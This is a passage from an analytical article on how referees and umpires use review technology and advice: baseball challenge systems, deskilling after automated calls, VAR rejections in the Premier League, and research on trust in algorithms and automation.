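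Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic*, studied 4.1 million calls made since 2015, including the first 1,974 games under the new system. Players challenged 8,447 calls in those games, and the system overturned 53.6% of them. Players challenge the calls that look wrong, so this doesn't mean that umpires get half of all their calls wrong.

At each edge of the strike zone, the researchers measured threshold by where umpires switched from calling balls to calling strikes, and sensitivity by how sharply they switched. A careless umpire would switch more gradually.

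In 2026 the switching point moved inwards more than expected from the trend since 2015, especially at the bottom of the zone and on the side furthest from the batter. Umpires called fewer strikes on pitches just outside the zone. The sharpness of the switch stayed close to its existing trend. As in tennis, the officials moved their threshold but showed no clear sign of taking less care.

But the league also changed the definition of the strike zone that year. The old rulebook described a three-dimensional space whose height depended on the batter's stance. The tracking system uses a flat rectangle 17 inches wide that runs from 27% to 53.5% of the batter's height. Umpires might have called fewer strikes because they feared a reversal, or because they were trying to apply the new zone.

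Lee and colleagues measured all twelve seasons against the 2026 rectangle and adjusted for differences between it and the official zone in earlier years, so that a change in the measurement wouldn't look like a change in the umpires. They note that they can't determine why the umpires changed, because every umpire got the challenges and the new definition at the same time.

The same problem affects the apparent gain in accuracy. When the most common type of fastball passed just outside the rectangle, umpires called it a strike 41.9% of the time in earlier seasons and 25.0% of the time in 2026. But some of the earlier calls were mistakes only by a standard that the league hadn't yet adopted. The share of fastballs just inside the rectangle that umpires wrongly called balls barely changed, from 15.3% to 15.4%.

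Umpires' calls after individual challenges are better evidence about review itself, because the definition of the zone didn't change during a game. When the system turned a ball into a strike, the umpire became more willing to call strikes at that edge of the zone for the rest of the game, compared with umpires whose calls the system had upheld. When it turned a strike into a ball, he seemed to become less willing, but that result could be chance. Neither change was detectable at the start of his next game.

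An umpire might adjust after a reversal because he wants to avoid a second public one, the motive named in the title of *Avoiding Being Caught*, a 2026 working paper on baseball by Michopoulos, Newberry and colleagues. He might also adjust because the reversal showed him where the edge of the strike zone was. But if he had learned that, we would expect him to remember it the next day. The adjustment is short-lived, which counts a little against learning, although the estimates for the next game are too imprecise to rule out a small lasting effect.

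Baseball players also left many wrong calls unchallenged, all of which the tracking system would have overturned. When a call was wrong by one to three inches and the fielding side had the right to challenge it, fielders did so 31% to 65% of the time, depending on the distance. Batters challenged only 19% to 30% of such calls.

Almog and colleagues' explanation for the shift in tennis doesn't carry over easily to baseball. Reversing a ball or strike call usually changes only the count, so neither mistake leaves the umpire facing the kind of argument that follows a wrong "out" call in tennis. The new definition of the strike zone is therefore a more plausible cause of the inward shift than it would be if these mistakes were as awkward to correct as those in tennis.

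### Losing the skill

Umpires in both studies still had to make the first call. Umpires' skills may be at more risk when a machine gives them the answer before they decide. Cho (2024), in *Essays on Human Capital*, examined what happened when baseball's minor leagues gave umpires automated ball-and-strike calls and later took them away.

The leagues did this at different times, and umpires moved between them, so Cho could compare the same umpire before, during and after the assistance, with a control group of umpires who never had it. With the system's help, umpires were 6.4 percentage points more accurate. When they went back to working alone, they were 2.0 points less accurate than before they first used it. That drop is roughly the difference between an average umpire and one near the bottom 5%.

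Umpires recovered slowly. After a full season with assistance, an umpire's accuracy was 3.6 points below its old level in his first game without it, 1.7 points below by the middle of the season and still about 1 point below at the end. Accuracy fell less after shorter periods of assistance. In 2023 one level of the minor leagues used the system for only half of its games, and the schedule left the number of assisted games an umpire worked in a row largely to chance. His accuracy fell by about 0.3 points after one assisted game and by about 1 point after two or three in a row.

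Cho concludes that lack of practice can't be the whole explanation for the fall in these umpires' accuracy after a season of assistance. His evidence comes from the pandemic, which cancelled the minor leagues' 2020 season. When the minor-league umpires returned, their accuracy had fallen by about 0.8 points compared with major-league umpires, much less than after a season of assistance. However, the comparison probably understates the effect of a missed year, because the major-league umpires' own season was delayed and shortened.

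The umpires may instead have got used to the machine's version of the strike zone, without becoming worse at seeing the ball. Cho also has figures for first base, where the umpire judges whether a runner arrives in time and the strike zone is irrelevant. Umpires who had previously worked with the automated system faced about 0.1 more replay requests per game there, an increase of 44%, and all of it came from successful challenges. This suggests a more general loss of sharpness or attention, but one extra request every ten games is a small effect to infer that from.

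The most skilled umpires lost the most, about 4.7 points, while the decline among the less skilled was too small to distinguish from chance. Some of that gap may be regression to the mean, since the umpires who look best in any one period include some who were lucky. But it also makes sense that umpires with more skill would lose more by not using it.

For fouls and handballs, IFAB's rule that the referee must decide first should keep him in practice. Goal-line technology gives him less practice, because its signal reaches his watch almost as soon as the ball crosses the line and he rarely has to decide before it arrives. If referees respond as baseball's umpires did, a referee who has waited for that signal for years will be worse at judging for himself whether the ball crossed the line when the signal doesn't come.

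## Why referees reject right advice

In October 2025, Bournemouth's Marcos Senesi brought down Ismaïla Sarr early in the second half at Crystal Palace. The referee, Jarred Gillett, showed Senesi a yellow card. The VAR, Alex Chilowicz, thought Senesi had denied Sarr an obvious goal-scoring opportunity, a red-card offence, and sent Gillett to the monitor. After "a lengthy delay" (Crystal Palace, 2025), Gillett kept the yellow card.

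The KMI panel decided by three votes to two that Gillett should have sent Senesi off. According to JOE (2026), Gillett felt the ball was travelling away from goal. The direction of play is one of four things a referee has to consider in such cases, along with the distance to goal, the attacker's chance of controlling the ball, and the position of the other defenders. The majority stressed control, because it thought Sarr was "very likely to gain possession". So Gillett and the majority could have agreed about everything on the screen and still disagreed about how much the ball's direction mattered.

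A year earlier, Gillett had been the VAR when Arsenal's William Saliba pulled down Bournemouth's Evanilson. He recommended a red card, and the referee, Rob Jones, changed his yellow to a red. The Premier League explains that the VAR determined the ball was moving towards goal and into Evanilson's path. Gillett may have applied the same test as VAR and as referee, and reached different decisions because the ball was going in different directions. That would make him a little strict about the ball's direction rather than unwilling to accept correction.

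The panel found only one other wrong rejection that season. Against Nottingham Forest, Manchester United's Bryan Mbeumo tried to control the ball with his knee, and it bounced up and lodged between his hip and right arm. Forest blocked his shot, and Matheus Cunha scored from the rebound. *Why Matheus Cunha's 'Handball' Goal for Man Utd vs. Nottingham Forest*, in Sports Illustrated, shows that the VAR, Matthew Donohue, spent almost two minutes on the footage before recommending a review. The referee, Michael Salisbury, took about another 90 seconds, then told the crowd that the handball was accidental and that the goal stood.

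Salisbury's conclusion followed from his premise, because an accidental handball that leads to a teammate's goal is not an offence. If Mbeumo had scored himself immediately after the ball touched his arm, the goal would have been illegal even if the contact was accidental. The decision therefore depended on whether Mbeumo had deliberately controlled the ball with his arm. The panel voted 4–1 that the goal should not have stood, and England's refereeing body had already admitted the mistake.

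Dermot Gallagher, a former Premier League referee, has a plausible explanation for Salisbury's decision. In Sky Sports' *Man Utd vs Nottingham Forest*, he suggests that Salisbury was "seduced" by guidance that a ball bouncing off a player's body onto his arm is usually an accident. The ball did hit Mbeumo's thigh first, but Gallagher thought that Mbeumo then brought his arm in and trapped it, and that the ball was briefly stationary. If Gallagher is right, Salisbury applied a sound rule to a case it didn't fit.

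A rule like that can lead a referee to reject good advice. Once Salisbury had classed the contact as an accident, another replay of the ball touching Mbeumo's arm would not have changed his mind, because the touch would have looked much the same either way. He needed to notice what the arm did afterwards. Gallagher said that Donohue had tried to guide Salisbury and had been very clear that he thought there was an offence.

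### Defending a public call

Perhaps referees sometimes keep a wrong call because they have already announced it to a full stadium. Commitment makes people less willing to change their minds. Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard tested this in *A study of normative and informational social influences upon individual judgment* (1955), where participants judged the lengths of lines while hearing other people give wrong answers. Those who had first written down their own answer were much less likely to go along with the group, even when nobody else would see what they had written.

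Commitment helped in that experiment because the group was wrong, but it would do harm with a good adviser. IFAB requires the referee to decide first, which creates this kind of commitment before every review.

However, this attachment can't be very strong among Premier League referees, who rejected only about 0.7% of right recommendations over four seasons. Video review may help them overcome it by giving them a respectable way to change their minds, since everyone knows the video showed them more than they saw live. They would have no such excuse if they reversed a call because players shouted at them.

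Attachment also fits Gillett's case better than Salisbury's. Gillett had considered Senesi's foul and chosen a yellow card, so he had an opinion to defend. Salisbury had awarded a goal, but he may not have formed any opinion about handball. If he never saw the ball touch Mbeumo's arm, he first saw it on the monitor and had only the award of the goal to defend.

An experiment could measure the effect of referees' attachment to their own calls by asking some referees to review their own calls and others to review identical calls made by a colleague, with the same footage and advice. If referees rejected right advice more often when the original call was theirs, attachment would explain the difference.

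### Discounting another person's opinion

A referee might reject advice simply because it is someone else's, even if he has no attachment to his first call. In *Advice taking in decision making*, Ilan Yaniv and Eli Kleinberger (2000) asked people to estimate the dates of historical events, showed them another person's estimates and let them revise their own. People moved towards the advice but gave their own opinions more weight than the adviser's, which Yaniv and Kleinberger call "egocentric discounting". They suggest this happens because people know the reasons behind their own answers but usually can't see the reasons behind anyone else's.

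How much harm this does depends on the adviser. Suppose a person's estimates are typically 10 years out, an adviser's are too, and their errors are independent. Giving the adviser half the weight would reduce the typical error to about 7.1 years:

√((0.5 × 10)² + (0.5 × 10)²) ≈ 7.1.

A person who gives an equally accurate adviser only 30% of the weight still reduces his typical error to about 7.6 years, which is most of the possible benefit. But if the adviser's typical error is only 5 years, the best weight for the advice is 80%, which gives an error of about 4.5 years. Someone who sticks to 30% will be off by about 7.2 years, much worse than if he had just copied the adviser.

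A referee can't choose a point between a penalty and no penalty, so for him discounting advice means treating it as weaker evidence than it is. In the earlier illustration, a flag from the good VAR was 80 times as probable after a wrong call as after a right one, and it raised the chance of error from 7.9% to 87%. Suppose the referee treats that flag as only half as strong, so that it would take two independent flags to convince him as much as one should. He then acts as if a flag were only √80, or about 9, times as probable after a wrong call, and puts the chance that he was wrong at 43%. If he thinks the two possible mistakes are equally bad and the replay doesn't help him, he will keep a call that he should change.

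In a monitor review, the VAR describes what he has seen and then shows it to the referee, which removes much of the cause Yaniv and Kleinberger give for discounting advice. This may help explain why Premier League referees reject so little right advice. If so, discounting should be more common when an adviser gives only his conclusion. A referee who hears "possible red card" without the reason is in roughly that position.

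### Losing confidence in a machine

Some people are especially reluctant to take advice from a machine. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) describes algorithm aversion as a tendency to resist relying on algorithms even when they demonstrably outperform people. Algorithm appreciation is the opposite tendency, to follow the same advice more readily when it comes from an algorithm than when it comes from a person.

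Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey (2015) ran the best-known experiments on aversion, in *Algorithm Aversion*. In some of the five studies, participants used information from business students' applications to forecast how well the students would perform. In others, they estimated how US states ranked by number of airline passengers. Participants first saw forecasts from a statistical model, a person, both or neither, and learned how accurate those forecasts were. They then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's next forecasts or a person's, which in some studies were their own.

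The model was more accurate than the people, but it still made mistakes. Participants who had seen its results were less confident in it and less likely to choose it than those who had not, even if they had watched it do better than the person. Its mistakes seem to have influenced them more than its greater accuracy.

An error ought to lower confidence in an aid, though usually by very little. If an aid has been right 93 times in 100 and then makes another mistake, its record falls from 93% to about 92%. An aid that has just made a terrible error on television may still deserve almost as much trust as it did the day before. (How trust changes over a season is a separate matter.)

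Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore (2019) found nearly the opposite in *Algorithm Appreciation*. Across six experiments, people made estimates, such as a stranger's weight from a photograph or the popularity of a song. In the basic design, they then received advice and could revise their answer. The researchers gave everyone the same advice, but told some that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. Participants usually relied on it more when they thought it came from an algorithm.

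Two differences between the experiments help reconcile these results. Dietvorst and colleagues found aversion after people had seen the algorithm make mistakes, while Logg and colleagues' participants mostly had no record of its errors. Dietvorst's participants also had to choose between the model and a human, whereas most of Logg's could move part of the way towards the advice.

Logg and colleagues found that people's preference for an algorithm's estimate was weaker when the alternative was their own estimate than when it was another person's. They also found that professional forecasters gave the algorithm's advice less weight than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result.

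Elite referees are experts, they compare advice with their own opinion, and they have seen plenty of technology fail. All of this makes aversion to algorithms more likely. But in a video review the advice comes from a colleague, whom a referee might trust even if he distrusts tracking cameras. Aversion would matter more for offsides measured by machine, though football gives referees few chances to reject those measurements.

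More recent evidence suggests that people outside sport often reject good advice from machines. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares members of the US Military Academy at West Point with the general public. It reports algorithm aversion rates of 45.1% and 44.4% in its two samples, and people in both were more likely to discount correct advice than to accept incorrect advice. Premier League referees, by contrast, are much more likely to accept incorrect advice than to reject correct advice.

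But the researchers counted any failure to follow correct advice as aversion. This measure can't separate people who dislike algorithms from people who overvalue their own answers and would reject a human adviser too. To distinguish them, a researcher would need to tell some participants that the same advice came from a person, as Logg and colleagues did. The difference from football is also less surprising than it seems, because a referee can check the VAR's recommendation against the footage, which gives it much better support than a bare answer from a computer.

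### Whether rank matters

Referees might also take advice less seriously when it comes from a colleague they regard as junior. *Who Rules in Times of the Video Assistant Referee?*, by Garretsen, Stoker and colleagues, starts from research on workplaces where lower-status staff, such as laboratory safety officers, have the authority to direct higher-status professionals. The professionals often disregard those directions, partly to reassert their position. A VAR overseeing a senior referee looks like a similar case.

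The researchers studied 531 matches in the top Dutch league over the 2019/20 and 2020/21 seasons. Referees had on average about nine years' experience at that level, and VARs about six. Younger and less experienced VARs recommended more reviews, and their matches also had more original decisions confirmed afterwards. The paper reports the same pattern for lower-ranked VARs. (On the ranking scale it describes, where 1 is highest and 5 lowest, the published coefficients would mean the opposite. The researchers probably reversed the scale for the analysis, because they also say that rank rises with age and experience.)

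The researchers seem to have counted confirmed decisions per match rather than per review, so their analysis may not show that referees resist inexperienced VARs. It has 531 observations, exactly the number of matches. The matches averaged 0.97 "VAR moments" each, so an analysis of individual reviews would have had about 515. Nearly 40% of the matches had no VAR moment and so couldn't contain a confirmed decision.

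Suppose an experienced VAR and a novice each work 100 matches, and the experienced VAR recommends 80 reviews while the novice recommends 120. Referees keep their original call in half of the reviews each VAR recommends, so they reject the experienced VAR's advice 40 times and the novice's 60 times. Per match, the novice's advice seems to fail 50% more often, although referees rejected the same share of each VAR's recommendations.

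The estimates can't remove this doubt. Referees with ten years' less experience had about 0.27 more VAR moments per match and 0.22 more confirmations. If both figures are counts, about four-fifths of the extra moments ended with the original decision standing. That would be a sign of extra resistance only if referees normally confirmed clearly less than four-fifths of VAR moments. Some VAR moments may also have involved no advice for the referee to reject, since there were more than two and a half times as many per match as there were reviews in Spitz and colleagues' international study.

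Even a higher confirmation rate per review would not show that referees had rejected right advice. Garretsen and colleagues infer that inexperienced VARs are more often wrong, and compare them with less skilled radiologists, who diagnose disease in more patients and also miss more cases. If inexperienced VARs give worse advice, referees should reject more of it. The status explanation predicts more specifically that a referee's resistance should grow with the gap in rank between him and the VAR, but the researchers looked for such an effect and found none. Dutch officials also come from one pool and swap roles during the season, which should blur any difference in status.

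The most conspicuous refusal in England in 2025/26 came from Farai Hallam, who was refereeing his first Premier League match. The VAR, Darren England, had done the job in the league for years. In the match, in January 2026, Manchester City were leading Wolves 1–0 when the ball hit the arm of Wolves' Yerson Mosquera in the penalty area. According to beIN Sports' *'We won despite them'* (2026), the VAR advised that Mosquera's arm was in an unnatural position. Hallam looked at the monitor and still gave no penalty.

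City's manager, Pep Guardiola, was furious, and Goal quoted him on the debutant in its headline, *'Now everyone will know him!'* But BBC Sport doesn't list Hallam's decision among the season's mistakes, and it says the panel voted the unlisted decisions correct. One match can't disprove a theory about status, though it is hard to see Hallam as a senior man putting a junior colleague in his place.

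### When the referee knows something the VAR doesn't

Some rejections are sensible because the referee has information the video room lacks. He may have heard a boot hit the ball, or had a view from behind a defender when every camera filmed from the side.

None of the reasons reported for Gillett, Salisbury and Hallam was of this kind. The VAR could see the ball's direction, Mosquera's arm and the movement of Mbeumo's arm. Each referee disagreed with his VAR about what the pictures meant, though both had seen them. Hallam's decision shows that a referee can be right to refuse without any private information, if he interprets the shared evidence better. But he needs a reason, other than being the referee, to think his interpretation is better.

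The Premier League totals suggest that referees usually have good reason to reject advice. Only about 7% of the VARs' recommendations were wrong, so if referees had chosen the 12 rejections at random, we would expect about one to be right. The panel's figures imply that nine were. Even if several of those nine are misclassified, referees rejected bad advice far more often than stubbornness alone would explain.

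This doesn't show where the referees got the information. They might have remembered something from the pitch, or noticed a flaw in the advice when they saw the replay. We could find out by showing the same clips and recommendations to referees who had not been at the match. If they spotted the bad advice just as often, the original referee's live view would have added little. If the original referee did better, especially on incidents where he had been close with a clear line of sight, that would be good evidence that he had private information. A merely stubborn referee would reject advice just as readily when players had blocked his view.

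To judge a single decision, an observer should look at what the referee said before he heard the advice. "I saw the defender touch the ball" is much stronger evidence if he said it at once than if he first said it at the monitor, when he might have been looking for a reason to keep his call. The observer should then check whether the VAR could see the touch too. If the footage clearly showed the touch, the VAR had probably considered it already, and the referee would be wrong to count it as new evidence.

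An observer also needs to know exactly what the VAR advised, which is often unclear from outside. When Jones declined to send off David Brooks, Gallagher could only wonder on Sky Sports whether the VAR thought that Brooks had pulled Marc Cucurella's hair. Hallam's decision not to give Arsenal a penalty against Hull in November 2026 was a wrong acceptance, although it looked like another refusal. Goal's *Why Arsenal should have been awarded a penalty against Hull* reports that the VAR had told him that Mendy was holding Havertz's shirt but that the foul could not count because Havertz was offside, and Hallam followed that advice.

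The KMI panel is in a better position than most observers because it hears the recordings of the referee and the VAR. But it doesn't accept evidence from clubs, according to Goal's Japanese report *プレミアリーグで判定巡る混乱*. The Football Association commission that rescinded Leny Yoro's red card did accept club evidence. Manchester United submitted an analysis claiming that Alexander Isak, even at full sprint, would have been at least 1.8 metres from the ball when the goalkeeper picked it up. The commission said it had no way to check the analysis, and the refereeing side submitted nothing in reply. The panel backed the red card without having United's figures.

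The two bodies may have disagreed partly because they had different evidence, and the same can happen between a referee and the panel that assesses him. If he rejects a recommendation because of something he saw from an angle that no camera covered, the panel can hear his account but can't see what he saw. It may then decide that the VAR was right and record his rejection as wrong, even though he had the best view.

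## How one relationship produces both errors

Over four seasons, Premier League referees accepted wrong advice from the video assistant referee (VAR) 24 times and rejected correct advice three times. A single referee whose attitude to the VAR never changed would make both errors, so they need not come from two kinds of referee, one gullible and one stubborn.

### A fixed habit is enough

Suppose an aid disagrees with a person 100 times and is right in 90 of those cases. The person accepts its advice 95% of the time, whether or not it is right. On average, he accepts 9.5 of the 10 wrong recommendations and rejects 4.5 of the 90 right ones, for a total of 14 mistakes. If he had accepted every recommendation, he would have made 10.

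A referee might know exactly how accurate a decision aid is and still use it badly. Suppose the aid is right 90% of the time, so he accepts 90% of its advice, but he can't tell which advice is wrong. In 100 decisions, he will on average accept wrong advice nine times and reject correct advice nine times. Psychologists call this strategy probability matching. Knowing how often the aid is right is no reason to accept its advice only that often.

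If advice is right with probability r, and a person accepts a share a of it without regard to merit, his error rate is

a(1 − r) + (1 − a)r.

Whenever the advice is right more than half the time, the number of errors falls as a, the share of recommendations accepted, rises, so the best blind habit is to accept everything. That can change if a wrongful change is worse than an error left standing. If it is nine times as bad, as guessed earlier, accepting all 100 recommendations makes 10 wrongful changes, for a total harm of 10 × 9 = 90. Rejecting them all leaves 90 errors standing, for a total harm of 90 × 1 = 90. Every blind mixture of the two also totals 90, so trusting the advice more or less would not help this person.

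He can do better only by telling good advice from bad. If he accepts 98% of the right advice and 50% of the wrong advice, he makes 6.8 mistakes, fewer than he would by accepting or rejecting advice without judging its quality. In signal detection terms, his sensitivity (d′) to the quality of the advice is about 2. In the third and fourth rows of the table, his sensitivity stays the same and only his readiness to accept advice changes. In the last row, his sensitivity rises to 3.

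| How he treats the advice | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Wrong rejections | Wrong acceptances | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed habit | 95% | 95% | 4.5 | 9.5 | 14.0 |
| Some discernment | 98% | 50% | 1.8 | 5.0 | 6.8 |
| Same discernment, warier | 90% | 22% | 9.0 | 2.2 | 11.2 |
| Same discernment, more trusting | 99% | 61% | 0.9 | 6.1 | 7.0 |
| Better discernment | 99% | 25% | 0.9 | 2.5 | 3.4 |

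Making the discerning person warier prevents 2.8 wrong acceptances but adds 7.2 wrong rejections. Making him more trusting has the opposite effect, on a smaller scale, so only better discernment reduces both kinds of error.

Premier League referees do have some discernment, since the panel's counts imply that most of the advice they rejected was wrong.

*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) mathematically models the same trade-off for a worker who can hand a task to an AI. In one example, the AI succeeds 65% of the time. A worker who believes the figure is 70% may delegate tasks he should have kept. One who believes it is 60% does more of the work himself, which avoids some harmful delegation but gives up some of the AI's benefit.

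### One level of trust for unlike cases

A referee can know how accurate his VAR is on average and still misjudge most of the advice he gets. Suppose the VAR makes 100 recommendations based on offside measurements, of which 99 are right, and 100 about fouls, of which 81 are right. The VAR is right 90% of the time overall, and the referee believes each recommendation has a 90% chance of being right. He studies each replay with a sensitivity of 1.5 and considers the two possible mistakes equally bad.

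The referee will then keep his call whenever the replay favours it by more than 9 to 1. That threshold is too high for fouls, where odds of just over 4 to 1 would justify keeping the call, and too low for offsides, where he should require 99 to 1.

The same belief makhim under-trust offside measurements and over-trust recommendations about fouls. He wrongly rejects about 1.3 of the 99 correct offside measurements, when he should reject almost none. He also accepts about 14.5 of the 19 wrong foul recommendations, and the right level of trust would cut that to about 11.

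Football referees rarely reject offside measurements needlessly, because they don't go to the monitor to check them. They use the monitor for fouls, where this referee would trust the VAR too much.

In an online experiment reported in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* (Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong, 2026), participants predicted demand for 20 products with the help of an algorithm's predictions. They tended to mix their own prediction with the algorithm's in a constant proportion, whether or not they knew something useful that the algorithm didn't. So they followed it too closely when their own information was valuable and not closely enough when it wasn't. This habit raised their prediction error by 20% to 61%.

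Giving an algorithm the same weight every time can cause large errors even if that weight is right on average. Suppose a forecaster's typical error is 5 units for one product and 20 for another, the algorithm's is 20 for the first and 5 for the second, and their errors are independent. The forecaster should give the algorithm about 6% of the weight for the first product and 94% for the second, which would leave a typical error of about 4.9 units for each. If he uses the average of those weights, 50%, for both products, his typical error is about 10.3 units. A referee makes the same kind of mistake if he gives the VAR as much weight on a foul he saw from five metres as on one that happened behind a crowd of players.

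People may also find it hard to keep several levels of trust in mind at once. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, had students classify shapes as circles or ellipses with suggestions from an automated aid. In the first experiment, a student worked for about an hour at a time with one aid, which was right either 82% or 50% of the time. In the second, aids of different reliability appeared in random order, and reliability affected the students' performance less. A referee who hears from video review about an offside, a handball and a shirt pull in one afternoon is closer to the second situation.

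The students had only two seconds to answer, though, whereas a referee has minutes. The researchers also left out four of the 36 students in the first experiment because those students usually answered wrongly on hard shapes when the better aid was wrong. The researchers took this as a sign of inattention, but over-reliance would produce much the same pattern.

Two pieces of equally accurate advice can also deserve different amounts of trust. Advice based on much the same view as the referee's own adds little. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, use the term "correlation neglect" for treating such advice as new evidence. A referee who gives it the same weight as advice based on an angle he never had will defer too much.

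### Misjudging oneself

A person can judge an aid's accuracy correctly and still rely on it too much or too little, because deciding whether to take advice also depends on how accurate they think they are themselves. In an experiment reported in *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI* (Caplin, Deming and colleagues, 2024), 732 people looked at 160 photographs and estimated the probability that each person shown was over 21. Most participants also saw an AI's estimate for half of the photographs. The AI was about as accurate as the top 6% of people working alone. The researchers told participants that it was better than the average person but not as good as the best.

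The AI raised accuracy by 6.9 percentage points, from 65.5%. Yet 68% of the people who had its help did worse than they would have by copying it.

Caplin and colleagues measured how well people's confidence in their own answers matched their accuracy. They call this calibration, a term this article otherwise uses for the match between trust in an aid and its reliability. When working alone, nearly 80% of people were overconfident, and confidence exceeded accuracy by 10.6 points on average. The more confident participants lost more on photographs where the AI was right, presumably because they overruled it, while the less confident lost more where it was wrong.

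The same aid, with the same description, led some people to make more wrong rejections and others to make more wrong acceptances. People who weren't very good at the task and knew it gained the most, nearly 10 points by the researchers' estimates.

A referee could make both errors by misjudging his own ability. He might overrate his ability to spot dives and underrate his ability to spot handballs, perhaps because commentators once criticized him for missing one. He would then reject too much of the VAR's advice about dives and accept too much about handballs, even if he judged the VAR's reliability correctly.

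In *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, Martin (2026) looked for the same pattern among 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. AI predictions raised their accuracy only from 90.09% to 90.61%. Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those whose confidence better matched their accuracy gained more from the AI. The difference was about half a percentage point for each standard deviation in that match, as large as the average gain from the AI.

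This evidence from professionals is useful but not strong. When Martin, who also worked on the photograph experiment, used a finer measure that compared confidence with accuracy in ten bands, the link was no longer statistically significant. The radiologists' accuracy was also measured by their agreement with five expert colleagues, so it has some of the weaknesses of a KMI panel vote.

In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found that people using an AI made two opposite mistakes. They gave its predictions too little weight, but they also put in less effort when it was confident. They underweighted the predictions more because they overrated their own information than because they underrated the AI. Such people don't under-trust the aid very much by the definition used here, even though they reject too much of its advice. Better information about the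 aid's accuracy would not fix most of that problem.

### Trust after a mistake

Trust also changes with experience. John Lee and Neville Moray studied this with a simulated pasteurisation plant, in which people could run the pumps by hand or leave them to automatic control. *Trust, control strategies and allocation of function in human-machine systems* (1992) reports that trust fell when the plant developed faults and recovered only gradually. *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1994) reports that people tended to choose automatic control when they trusted it more than they trusted themselves, and manual control when they didn't.

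A referee's reliance on the VAR can therefore change while his trust in it stays the same. If he had a terrible match last Saturday, he may defer to the VAR more this Saturday, even though it hasn't improved.

A referee whose trust follows recent events will also trust the VAR too much just before a mistake and too little just after it. For example, a VAR might be right in 93% of his recommendations, while the referee revises his trust after each one, moving it a fifth of the way towards 100% when the advice is right and a fifth of the way towards zero when it is wrong. After a long run of good advice, the referee trusts the VAR almost completely. The next mistake cuts his trust to about 80%, and it takes five right recommendations to bring it back above 93%.

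If the referee's trust moved only a fiftieth of the way toward each new result, one mistake would lower it from 93% to about 91%, a much more sensible drop. But he would be slow to notice a real change, such as the rapid improvement of Israel's VARs in their first year.

Referees have little direct experience of VAR recommendations. The KMI panel's totals imply about 113 recommendations a season in the Premier League, of which about eight are wrong. If 20 referees shared them equally, each would receive five or six a season and a wrong one every two or three seasons. Most of what a referee believes about VARs must therefore come from colleagues, training and television.

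The mistakes people hear about aren't representative either. Zhang and colleagues review earlier research in which an aid's failures on easy tasks damaged trust more than failures on hard ones, because they were easier to notice. When Luis Díaz's goal for Liverpool was disallowed, everybody could see the mistake because he was plainly onside, but when a VAR misjudges whether a challenge was careless, half the audience may agree with the decision. If referees respond to visible mistakes as people did in those studies, they could lose the most trust in measurements such as offside, which are the most reliable advice they get.

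The best-known experiments on visible errors are in *The role of trust in automation reliance* (2003), by Mary Dzindolet and colleagues. Students looked for a camouflaged soldier in photographs of countryside, with help from an automated aid. They trusted the aid at first, but after seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even a reliable one unless the researchers explained why it might go wrong. The explanation made them trust and rely on the aid more, even when that trust was unwarranted.

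An explanation should restore trust only if it helps a person predict the next failure or shows that someone has removed the cause. Hawk-Eye's account of the missed Sheffield United goal helps with prediction, because a referee can learn from it to be suspicious of a silent watch when players pile up on the goal line. The explanation for the Díaz error, a "lapse of concentration", is much less useful, because a lapse might happen during any check and a referee on the pitch can't predict it.

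People may also misjudge an aid when they are told its true reliability. In an experiment by Barg-Walkow and Rogers, summarised by Zhang and colleagues, people ran a simulated warehouse with an aid that was right 75% of the time. The researchers told some that it was 60% reliable, some 75% and some 90%. Those told 60% or the true figure ended up underestimating the aid, while those told 90% gave more accurate estimates.

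Even a correct estimate of an aid's reliability may not improve decisions much. Zhang and colleagues cite work by Merritt and others, who found no evidence that people who adjusted better to changes in reliability performed better or caught more of the aid's failures. That makes sense if the problem is discernment, because knowing that 7% of recommendations are wrong doesn't help a referee decide whether a particular recommendation is wrong.

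But people can learn which advice to doubt, given enough practice. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, asked 200 participants to predict whether an AI's answers were correct, using the confidence it expressed. The AI was overconfident for some participants and underconfident for others, and for one group its answers were more likely to be wrong when it expressed more confidence. People learned to correct for the distortion in every condition. However, they had not announced answers of their own before judging the AI's, and they had far more practice than a referee gets from five or six recommendations a season.

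### False alarms and misses

An aid can raise a false alarm, as when a VAR recommends changing a correct call, or miss a mistake. A VAR with a stricter threshold for speaking up raises fewer false alarms but misses more mistakes, which also changes how far the referee should trust the VAR's silence. The table shows the VAR from the earlier illustration at three thresholds, checking 1,000 calls of which 79 are wrong.

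| VAR's threshold | Calls flagged | Flagged calls that are wrong | Unflagged calls that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 43 | 98% | 96.1% |
| Middle | 72 | 87% | 98.3% |
| Lenient | 120 | 62% | 99.4% |

The lenient VAR is right about 95% of all calls, counting both flags and silences. A referee who applied that figure to both would over-trust the flags by 33 percentage points and slightly under-trust the silences. With the strict VAR, the referee should believe nearly every flag but be a little more doubtful of silences.

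Joachim Meyer (2001) separated these two kinds of trust in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*. He used "compliance" for acting when an alarm sounds and "reliance" for not acting when it is silent. In principle, false alarms should reduce only compliance, and misses should reduce only reliance.

People don't fully separate how they respond to an aid's alarms (compliance) from how they respond to its silence (reliance). In *On the independence of compliance and reliance* (2007), Stephen Dixon, Christopher Wickens and Jason McCarley had 32 students do a tracking task while watching for faults with an automated aid. An aid that tended to miss faults seemed to affect only how the students treated its silence. An aid prone to false alarms affected how they treated both its alarms and its silence, and it harmed their overall performance more.

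Perhaps false alarms spread distrust because people notice them. A student who responds to an alarm and finds nothing wrong has seen the aid fail, but he may never learn about a fault that both he and the aid missed. If he then concludes that the aid is generally poor, he will start checking for faults even when it raises no alarm, though he can usually trust the silence of an aid that raises too many alarms.

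England's VARs lean towards silence as a matter of policy, and their silence may be more reliable than their advice, even though the panel has found many more missed interventions (85) than wrong recommendations (33). If they check about as many incidents per match as the VARs in Spitz and colleagues' international study, they have stayed silent about 6,300 times in four seasons and been wrong in roughly 1.4% of those cases, compared with 7% of their recommendations. A referee who judged his VAR by the number of television arguments about each kind of error could easily think the silence was less reliable.

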